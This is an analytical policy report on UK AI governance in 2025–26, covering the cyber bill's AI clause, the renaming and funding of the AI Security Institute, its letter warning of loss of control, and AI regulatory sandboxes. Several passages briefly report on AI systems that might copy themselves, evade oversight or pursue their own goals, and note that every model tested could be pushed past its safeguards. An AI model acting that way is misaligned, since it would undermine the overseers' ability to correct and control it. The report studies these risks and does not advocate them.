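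These two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Telecompaper's summary describes the government's aim, while Smith was writing about what the wording would permit. An investigator trying to find out why an AI agent damaged a water company's network may well need to inspect the developer and test the model. The regulations will determine whether officials can do this routinely or only after an incident.

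Smith also objected to the timing. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The complaint is reasonable for a power that could be so broad, particularly as ministers had promised a full consultation on frontier legislation. MPs did have another stage at which to examine the changes, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

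### An example from the energy industry

Smith illustrates how the clause might work with an energy company that uses an AI model. Suppose the company supplies electricity to a large region and uses a frontier model, bought directly from an American developer, to help run the software that balances its network.

The energy company has security duties under the 2018 regulations because it operates an essential service, but the American developer has none. The cyber bill could change this by letting a regulator designate the developer as a "critical supplier", a company whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

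Under the bill as ministers introduced it in 2025, a critical supplier must provide goods or services directly to the regulated company and rely on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also believe that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The supplier of an AI model might meet this test if an energy company used the model to help balance the electricity network, but probably not if the company used it only to draft letters to customers.

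After designating the developer, the regulator could enforce whatever security duties the regulations set. Smith reads the October clause as also letting the government inspect the company, test the model or tell the developer to test it. If the danger were serious enough, a minister might use the August power to order the energy company to stop using the model.

Each of these steps depends on someone's judgement, so the bill does not automatically regulate every AI company with a customer in the energy industry. How the customer gets the model could matter too. If the energy company rented the model through a cloud service, its direct supplier might be the cloud company. Smith thought that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could also come within the bill. That would stretch the original test considerably, since such a developer may not know that the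 energy company exists.

The original test for critical suppliers was written for incidents that affect a supplier's systems, such as an attack on a developer's computers. But a model might cause trouble by itself while all those systems were working normally. Narayan's concern with loss of control suggests that ministers wanted the bill to cover this kind of failure too.

### How much of the promise the clause replaces

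The clause could put legal duties on AI developers for the sake of security, which goes some way towards the binding rules Labour promised. But it would bring a developer within the law for a different reason.

| | Frontier law promised in January 2025 | Cyber bill with the October clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most powerful models | Essential services and their important suppliers, which may include AI developers |
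| Reason for covering them | How powerful their models are | How much an essential service depends on them |
| Main danger | Undefined "critical risks" from the next generation of models | Disruption of essential services, including through AI |
| Next step for the details | A consultation, then a bill | A consultation with industry, then regulations |
| Position on 30 November 2026 | No bill | Before Parliament |

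The bill's reason for covering a company matters most before a model's release, when no essential service depends on the model yet. Its developer might already be a critical supplier because of an earlier model, but a developer that supplies no essential services would probably remain outside the bill, however dangerous its new model was. The same would be true after release if the model was popular with the public and could help someone make a biological weapon, but played no part in running essential services.

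The bill had nearly completed its passage by late November but was not yet law. On 28 November, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill's new duties to tell customers about serious incidents as proposals. Two days later, the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" the bill and would table another amendment.

That amendment followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the bill's rules.

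### Burnham's four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his position on frontier AI on 30 November, at the same hearing before senior MPs where he announced his Cabinet committee on AI. He had recently spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AISI had written to him about the growing risks. He warned that companies might soon develop AI with little or no human involvement, and that systems could then improve themselves in ways people did not fully understand and might not be able to control.

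He called for international agreement on what he termed four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve good ends, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

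Burnham wants governments to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

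The second and third guardrails closely resemble the duties one would expect in a frontier AI law. A British law could require developers to disclose risks, report incidents and allow independent testing. Burnham seems to have accepted the case for such duties but decided to seek them abroad first. The cyber bill was the only domestic legislation his office mentioned in its account of the plan.

An international agreement has one clear advantage, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and their own governments can regulate them more effectively than Britain can. Reynolds said on 6 December that the concentration of frontier development in those two countries limited what Britain could do alone, and warned that unilateral rules might restrict British access to foreign technology. However, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has at least one developer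 to regulate.

The disadvantages are delay and weak enforcement. The G20 works by consensus, so any large member can weaken a proposal it dislikes, and G20 declarations do not bind companies. Even a treaty would not normally create duties that a British court could enforce until Parliament had put them into domestic law. The Manchester Compact would therefore give Britain binding rules only if Parliament passed the kind of legislation that ministers have been putting off.

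Burnham could have pursued a British law alongside the compact. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had appeared 12 days before his hearing and listed ten gaps in AI safety arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models. Reynolds had rejected compulsory testing, the option that would have done most to reduce AISI's reliance on the companies' permission. But his reply did not rule out other kinds of frontier law, such as a requirement to report serious incidents.

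### Why the law did not come

Of the explanations for the first delay, **alignment with Washington** has the best direct evidence. In February 2025, shortly after Trump took office and just before the consultation was due, Labour sources told the Guardian that this was the reason. The later American request that companies keep unreleased models from AISI showed how much Britain had to lose from a quarrel, but it came too late to have caused the first delay.

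American pressure does not explain everything that followed. Washington dropped its request by 11 October 2026, and the British government tabled its AI clause eight days later. There is no sign that one caused the other, since Narayan had said that ministers were already looking at the bill. But fear of Washington evidently did not prevent all legislation, and Reynolds still did not support compulsory tests in December, despite the softer American stance.

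**Fear of losing investment** is a plausible explanation for the delay, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The promised law was part of a programme for growth, so the government had reason to avoid anything that might drive developers away. But delay also had a drawback by the government's own reasoning, because it left companies without the certainty that ministers had promised them. And when Reynolds argued against compulsory testing, he said he worried that Britain might lose access to foreign models, which is a separate matter from losing foreign investment.

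**A crowded legislative timetable** can explain only part of the delay. The cyber bill took 16 months to go from announcement to introduction and was still before Parliament a year later. A frontier AI bill might have taken at least as long, because it involved harder technical questions and there was less agreement about its purpose. But the government had not taken the first step, a consultation, which would have used hardly any of Parliament's time. The May 2026 programme also included bills on sporting events and peerages, so the absence of a frontier AI bill was at least partly a matter of priorities.

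The consultation was already more than a year overdue when Burnham took office in July 2026, so the change of government cannot explain the missed date in 2025. It may help to explain why the plan for compulsory testing later lapsed. New ministers had to decide whether to continue work they had not started, while civil servants responsible for AI were moving into different departments. The Guardian reported that the work lapsed, but its report does not establish that the reshuffle was the cause.

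Ministers also seem never to have settled **what the law was for**, and this explains more of the later delay than the other reasons do. Starmer's government left the risks undefined in January 2025. The plan then grew to include copyright, and Breese found Burnham's ministers still divided in October 2026 over which risks to address. The cyber bill was easier to agree on because it had a clear purpose, protecting services such as electricity and water. Ministers could add AI to it without deciding which frontier models were too dangerous to release.

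## Why did the AI Safety Institute become the AI Security Institute?

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a month after the action plan came out. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The institute kept most of its research, but ministers gave it a new team on crime and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

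### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that the announcement came three days after an international AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government had complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

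The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the new remit. AISI was to study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, would study subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

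The release also says that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained that AISI's staff were scientists and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", which he regarded as a job for politicians.

This argument is stronger for free speech than for bias. Scientists can measure whether a model gives worse medical advice to women than to men, and politicians can then decide how much difference the law should tolerate. The same division applies to AISI's work on weapons, where its researchers measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen and leave others to decide how much help is too much.

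On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement to explore uses of AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the release that he hoped government agencies would use the company's assistant, Claude, and that Anthropic would keep working with AISI. The government therefore presented security research and a commercial opportunity as parts of one policy.

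### Safety as security, and security as growth

One explanation is that the renaming allowed safety research to continue. On this view, "safety" had become an awkward word by early 2025 because Donald Trump was back in the White House and the British government was preoccupied with growth, so ministers needed to present research on dangerous AI as a way to protect national security and help the economy.

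Kyle made most of this argument himself. He told the Munich audience that Britain could have none of the prosperity promised in the action plan unless it dealt with AI's risks, because businesses would only use technology they trusted. He said that "security and innovation go hand in hand" and assured companies that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access". But he did not say that the institute had been in danger, or that he had chosen the name to protect it. The claim that the new name saved AISI is an inference from what ministers said and what happened afterwards.

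Ministers continued to justify work on AI security by its contribution to economic growth. When they launched a £5 million fund for outside research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000, they expected it to raise public confidence and so increase AI adoption across the economy, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Asked in Parliament a year later whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was good enough, Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI worked with the national security community to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

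The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The technology minister Liz Lloyd named the center among AISI's foreign partners in Parliament in March 2026 (Lloyd 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI coordinates a group of such bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also doesn't have "safety" in its name.

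The explanation is that the safety work continued because of how ministers presented it. It is much easier to check whether the work continued than whether the presentation was the reason.

### Money, staff and research since the renaming

Four sources give figures on funding and resources, but the figures cover quite different things. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own resources on its website in mid-2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the new money in that year's Budget. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to Parliament about loss of control, gives a total for grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group that studies automated decisions, reported AISI's allocation in the 2025 spending review.

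| Figure | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 specialists | Narayan, October 2026 | Technical staff only; AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately |
| £66 million a year | AI Security Institute | Funding for the whole institute, before the 2026 Budget |
| About A$460 million | ADM+S Centre | AISI's allocation in the 2025 spending review, with no period stated |
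| £120 million | HM Treasury | Additional money for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, with no period stated |
| £500 million | Prime Minister's Office | Frontier testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |
| Up to £27 million | Narayan | Grants from the Alignment Project, a group of funders that includes AISI |

Judging by the Australian figure, AISI's budget was due to rise. At two Australian dollars to the pound, A$460 million is £230 million, or about £77 million a year if spread over the three years for which the 2025 review set day-to-day budgets. This is only an estimate, since the money may cover a different period, but it would explain why people sometimes put AISI's budget at about £80 million when the institute's own figure is £66 million.

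Only £120 million of the £500 million in the Budget is for AISI, assuming the larger sum includes the smaller. A new biosecurity programme gets £165 million. It is unclear how much AISI's annual budget will rise, because we don't know how many years the £120 million has to last. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, a large increase for a body of this size.

AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than four times as many by October 2026. Some of that growth came before the renaming, so the renaming can't explain all of it. The budget figures are less useful for comparison because none of them gives AISI's annual funding for 2024.

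The research agenda is better evidence that safety work continued. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute gave seven examples of its research areas:

- **Cyber misuse:** how much AI can help someone carry out a cyber attack.
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections prevent misuse.
- **Alignment:** how reliably AI systems behave as intended.
- **Control:** how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned.
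- **Autonomy:** whether systems can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.
- **Human influence:** how AI might sway people's views and reduce their independence.
- **Societal resilience:** how society can cope as important sectors adopt AI.

Only the first two are mainly about criminals and hostile states. Alignment, control and autonomy all relate to loss of control, a traditional concern of AI safety researchers. Kyle had kept it in the remit from the start. He said at Munich that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.

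Published evaluations are harder to count meaningfully. AISI publishes technical papers and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it offers its testing software, Inspect, free to other researchers. But it also reports some results privately to companies and governments, so the number of papers it publishes is a measure of its activity and gives little indication of how many dangerous models it has examined.

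On these measures the safety work survived and probably grew, but it is much less clear that the security label was the reason. A month before Kyle changed the name, ministers had agreed in their response to the action plan to keep supporting AISI, so the institute did not appear to be in danger. The £120 million came in October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents that would have worried any government. Even the US government had become more interested in testing by then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled AISI's approach.

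The security label may still have helped AISI find allies. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, included autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual account of threats to the country. In remarks quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said that AISI, MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, should be thinking about the problem. He added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario. Ministers would listen more closely to an intelligence chief than to an academic about loss of control, though MI5 might have taken an interest whatever AISI was called.

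### Did only the label change?

The government gave two accounts of how much the institute had changed. Its press release called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a reset. But in the same release, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, ministers told both Houses that national security and protection from crime would "continue" to guide policy, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

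The suggestion that the renaming was cosmetic came partly from the government itself. It was useful for reassuring AISI's researchers, many of whom had left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. It also fits the research agenda fairly well, since AISI was already testing models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers before the renaming in February 2025.

But the institute did take on new work, including the criminal misuse team and the work with the Home Office. Fraud and abuse images are serious harms that people can already cause with fairly ordinary AI tools, whereas AISI had concentrated on what the most advanced models might make possible. Ministers also narrowed what the institute could do in future by ruling out a focus on bias, even if it had never done much on the subject.

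### The harms that AISI no longer covers

Critics objected most strongly to this narrowing. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that national security was an essential duty but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He said this could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

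The government replied that other officials would deal with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was working on it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and its AI assurance programme.

Dividing the work like this is reasonable in principle. Most harmful bias arises in decisions about people, and a laboratory testing frontier models may never see those decisions. Britain left AI to sector regulators for the same reason.

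It leaves a gap, though, because AISI has pre-release access to models that the rest of government lacks. If a frontier model consistently gave lower scores to job applications from people with foreign names, hundreds of companies might build recruitment software on it and inherit the fault. AISI would be well placed to find this before any of them did, but it has instructions to concentrate on other things, and a competition for new ideas about fairness is not a substitute for testing the model.

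Kyle's answer also relied on DSIT, which Burnham's government abolished in July 2026. His assurance that "my Department" was handling bias therefore no longer shows who is responsible for it.

The criticism should not be overstated, because AISI took on more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm ordinary people. It also studies manipulation and societal resilience. According to HM Treasury, the 2026 Budget provided £10 million a year for research into how AI will change work, although that money is separate from AISI's. The renaming mainly pushed aside unfair treatment by AI systems that work as their makers intended, without criminal involvement.

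### Security work and public scrutiny

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different worry, that using frontier AI in defence and national security brings its own security risks because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models. It saw AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards such uses.

Closer ties with defence and intelligence could also make AISI's findings harder for outsiders to check. Some secrecy is justified. If AISI finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the method would put people at risk. But secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment or a minister from awkward questions, and the public cannot easily tell why a finding has been withheld.

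Kyle gave an example of the problem in his Munich speech. He had told AISI to test models from any country, whether or not their makers released them openly, but said that "we can't discuss these results publicly" and would share them with allies. He did disclose some general findings, including that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. The public therefore learned that the weakness was widespread, but not which companies had done most to fix it.

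The government defends AISI as a scientific body that publishes its research, and the institute's publications support this. Kyle also promised Onwurah that he would keep both Houses informed. AISI's leaders have come from varied backgrounds. Its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, but its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from AI companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on its advisory board.

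Parliament has had some difficulty questioning AISI. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The committee needed AISI's evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

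Poor organisation is a simpler explanation for the delay than secrecy, since AISI had changed departments that summer and nothing in Byrne's letter suggests secrecy was the cause. The episode still shows that the arrangements for scrutiny are weak, because a committee of MPs had to chase a publicly funded body for a meeting while writing a report on its area of work.

### What AISI lacks without an Act of Parliament

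Ministers could change AISI easily because it has no basis in statute. Kyle changed its name and remit in a speech, without a vote in Parliament, and wrote to the relevant committee chair ten days later. In January 2025 the government had said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so.

A peer asked in October 2025 whether ministers planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. She did not mention statutory status, which Parliament could grant while leaving AISI as a research body with no power over companies.

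Burnham's July 2026 reorganisation showed the same weakness in a different way. He moved AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, under Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. In the Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum. According to Saran, the minister Ruth Anderson replied that Narayan had a seat at Cabinet.

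Kyle had brought AI security and the government's cyber policy closer together. The Record reported that the move separated them for the first time, because cyber policy went to the culture department. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that this raised doubts about whether AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which depend on close collaboration, could stay coordinated. By October, however, ministers had the two bodies working together on plans for incidents involving AI agents.

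AISI's objectives, its freedom to publish and its director's job security currently depend on ministers' goodwill. An Act could give the institute lasting objectives, including work on loss of control, so that a minister would have to persuade Parliament to drop one. It could also require an annual report and let the institute publish findings without a minister's approval, and it might protect the director from dismissal for unwelcome advice.

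A statute would have limits. The Treasury could still cut AISI's budget, and an Act written in 2025 might well have fixed the narrower remit in law. Statutory status would not by itself give AISI access to models either. Anthropic reportedly withheld one from it in 2026, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Some independence might also reduce AISI's influence, because it now works in the prime minister's office and can reach him quickly.

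### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI used that access in November, when its directors sent Burnham a four-page letter the day before he was due to appear before senior MPs. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about loss of control, the part of AISI's work that fits least easily under the heading of crime and national security.

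AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which systems would improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". This matters for safety because people need time to understand one model before it helps to build another.

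The directors believed that AI's abilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They were more certain that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported some of the measurements behind the warning. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. It had found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. At the eight-month rate, tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with more than five times as long if the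 length doubles every five months.

These figures show fast progress in one skill, not that an AI system is about to escape control. A model that is good at cyber attacks may still do exactly what its user asks. But the skill is relevant to both dangers, because a system that can break into computers could do so for a criminal or, if it were badly misaligned, to pursue its own goals.

Burnham quoted the directors' conclusion to the MPs and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. After this, it is hard to suspect that the renamed institute would keep quiet about loss of control.

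The timing helped, because the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the week before, and Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister less interested in the subject could have kept the letter private. Burnham responded by calling for international guardrails, but six days later his business secretary publicly opposed compulsory testing.

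## What were existing regulators asked to do for growth?

Clifford wanted Britain's sector regulators to learn more about AI, encourage "safe AI innovation", run sandboxes and report every year on what they had done for growth. Britain has no general AI law, so these regulators provide most of the public's protection from harmful AI products. In October 2025 ministers went further and proposed a power to suspend some existing rules while companies tested AI on real customers.

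### How a medical regulator deals with an AI product

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the law on medical devices, which covers some software. A recent example is "ambient voice technology", which transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a summary for the patient's record. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the paper in which ministers proposed the new power, describes how the law applies to this technology.

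Software that only takes dictation faces lighter requirements than software that influences decisions about a patient's care. If a tool counts as a medical device, its maker must provide evidence that it is acceptably safe and effective and works consistently for its intended purpose. Tools that do more complex tasks fall into higher risk classes and require more evidence. None of these requirements depends on a law about AI.

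Existing regulation still leaves gaps. A simple dictation tool that doesn't advise anyone on treatment can still mishear a dose and put the wrong figure in a patient's record. The main safeguard is the doctor who should check the summary. Some rules were also written for products that stay the same after approval, but developers often update AI models. The company that trained the underlying model may have no dealings with the MHRA, and DSIT acknowledges that some regulators lack AI skills.

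The MHRA is using its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, to find out how developers can keep updating their models without endangering patients or going through an excessive approval process each time. Participants in the second phase include TORTUS, a voice tool in the lowest risk class. The Airlock now has funding for several years, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report July 2026* (2026). The government has also tabled amendments to its Health Bill that would support a future licensing system for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

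### Money, guidance and annual reports

A year after Clifford asked the government to fund regulators' AI expertise, DSIT cited a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund in its progress update on the plan. Together they come to £12.5 million, slightly more than the £10 million the previous government offered in February 2024. In the same update, DSIT put AISI's allocation from the 2025 spending review at £240 million, about 19 times as much, although AISI has no enforcement powers. Regulators can also spend on AI from their ordinary budgets.

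The government was slow to issue the guidance, and a year after the action plan, regulators had not yet begun the annual reporting that Clifford wanted. DSIT wrote in January 2026 that regulators would publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation, following guidance from the government, and would then "begin to report on this annually".

Suppose the MHRA spends eight months examining a voice tool and then refuses it because the tool sometimes invents symptoms. Clifford's proposed measures, such as the time taken to decide on licences, would record a slow decision but not count the patients who avoided a false diagnosis. Prevented harm is hard to count because nobody can observe what would have happened, but regulators could report the products they refused or withdrew, the complaints they received and the injuries they investigated.

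Other critics think the costs of regulation go uncounted. Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue in *Taming Leviathan* that governments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on departments' budgets. They cite survey figures in which the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. If they are right, measuring the speed of decisions corrects a real bias. That is a good reason to publish figures on delay alongside figures on harm, but Clifford asked only for figures on delay.

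### A stronger growth duty

Many British regulators already have a legal duty to have regard to economic growth, known as the growth duty, which Clifford cited as a reason for them to support innovation. Ministers now want to strengthen this duty through a Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech of May 2026. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), listed regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, would get a mandate to "prioritise growth without undermining their important core functions". Ministers would also gain the power to issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for a particular regulator, and regulators would have to report on their progress.

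According to the notes, the legislation is "not about deregulation" and core duties, such as safety, would still come first. This is reassuring when a regulator can serve both growth and its core duties, for example by answering companies' questions faster, but less helpful when an inspector has to decide whether a warehouse robot needs another month of tests.

In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) doubts that the stronger duty would make any real difference to regulators' decisions without other changes. If Carr is right, the duty would do little to help growth or harm safety. The power to issue steers could matter more, because a minister could use it to press a particular regulator. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected this power to be especially controversial in the House of Lords because it raises questions about regulators' independence.

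Some regulators already describe supporting innovation as part of their job. An executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office called supporting responsible AI innovation "a priority and a duty", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal sector chosen as first participant in Government AI ‘sandbox’ programme*. This statement isn't evidence that the office has become more lenient with companies that break the law.

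### Clifford's body with a "higher risk tolerance"

Clifford's central licensing body, which could override sector rules, was a fallback in case individual regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation. That worry has some merit, because people blame regulators for accidents they allowed but seldom for useful products they delayed. He suggested testing the body on a small scale first.

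Such a central body could, for example, license a trial of delivery robots, even though no specific framework covers them and some of the laws on what may use British pavements date back to 1835. If a robot knocked someone over, the injured person could be sure of compensation from the state, but the company would have had less reason to be careful. The body would have some reason for caution because it would bear the cost of accidents, although its mandate would be to promote innovation.

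### The powers sought for the AI Growth Lab

DSIT proposed a version of this idea on 21 October 2025 and called it the AI Growth Lab. It had not decided who should run the Lab. A single government body could run it, with regulators on an oversight committee, or a lead regulator could run each sandbox in its own field.

The proposal was more cautious than Clifford's on liability. People harmed in a trial would keep their rights to redress under consumer law, contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), which suggests that companies would remain responsible for their products. DSIT also wanted Parliament to list "red lines", rules that no trial could relax, and intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property.

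One of DSIT's own examples is hard to square with that list. Under the regulations on medical radiation, an identifiable, registered health professional must be responsible for interpreting a scan. AI can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it cannot legally do the job alone. The Lab might change this as follows:

1. Parliament passes an Act that allows ministers to create sandboxes.
2. Ministers make regulations for a radiology sandbox, which suspend the requirement for a human interpreter for a limited time.
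3. Companies apply for licences that set out the safeguards, monitoring and restrictions for each trial.
4. The AI reads real patients' scans by itself. The Lab supervises and can stop the trial at any time.
5. If the results are good, ministers make the change permanent through further regulations.

Patients could gain a lot from this. According to the government's notes on the King's Speech, nearly 750,000 imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks in the past year, and each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. A rule meant to protect patients can therefore harm them if there are too few radiologists to comply with it quickly.

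But the radiation regulations exist to protect patients, partly by requiring an accountable professional. It is difficult to see how this trial could go ahead if "safety provisions" are off limits. If it can, the red line must cover only some safety rules, and DSIT did not specify which.

The later King's Speech notes describe the powers no more clearly. In them, the government promised strict safeguards, "including protections for consumers, workers and human rights", but did not repeat the promise to exclude safety provisions and intellectual property from trials. Ministers may not have dropped these exclusions, since the word "including" allows for other safeguards. Only the wording of the bill will settle the question.

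### From a call for evidence to a bill

DSIT accepted comments on the proposal until 7 January 2026. In *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, the trade association techUK welcomed the proposal, saying it would help companies develop and deploy AI safely. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* was also favourable, but argued that the Lab would not remove the biggest barriers to adoption: a lack of skills, data that was not ready for use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. BILETA, an association for the study of law and technology, wanted strict corporate liability and a requirement that AI systems be explainable.

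The Royal Statistical Society's point is awkward for the government's case, since suspending a regulation won't help a hospital whose disorganised records prevent it from using an AI tool.

DSIT promised to publish a summary of all the responses but does not appear to have done so. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether it would publish a response, Narayan replied that what the government had learned would inform further policy. Without the summary, outsiders can't tell how many respondents wanted stricter red lines.

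Ministers told the Lords in March 2026 that they intended to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026), and the sandbox powers became part of the Regulating for Growth Bill. The government's programme included a power to relax rules that get in the way of AI but no dedicated AI bill, as Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) pointed out.

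In June the government first launched a weaker, advisory version of the AI Growth Lab for legal services. Through it, four bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, help companies understand existing rules. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* says that taking part is not regulatory approval and does not change legal requirements. Applications opened on 3 August.

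On 7 September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the statutory powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), so at the end of 2026 the Growth Lab could still only give advice. In the same speech Healey told the government to embrace risk where necessary, and ministers were told that they need not always hold public consultations. Ministers would create each of the Lab's sandboxes through secondary legislation, which Parliament usually cannot amend, so consultation might be the only chance for patients or workers to influence the details.

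### Do sandboxes make regulators less protective?

Critics worry that regulators told to promote growth will protect people less. Supporters reply that sandboxes let regulators supervise new products closely and learn about them before millions of people use them. That reply is convincing for the Airlock and the advisory Growth Lab, because neither suspends the law and the MHRA can study voice tools while their makers can still change them.

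Powers to suspend the law need stronger evidence, and most of the government's evidence comes from finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox for financial technology companies in 2016, and Clifford relied on the Bank for International Settlements study of those companies' funding. DSIT added that the FCA's wider innovation programme had sped up firms' route to market by 40%. DSIT also expected companies in the Growth Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would outside it.

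None of this evidence shows whether customers of sandbox firms lost money more often than other people, which is needed to judge the critics' objection. Selection may also partly explain the investment figures, because a firm good enough to win a place might have impressed investors anyway. Finance companies can usually repay customers who lose money, but no payment can undo the harm to a patient whose cancer went untreated because software missed it.

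Regulators can also learn a good deal without suspending any rules. A hospital could have AI and a radiologist read the same thousands of scans, then compare the results. The law already allows AI to assist in this way. A new power is needed only to let AI read scans without anyone checking its readings.

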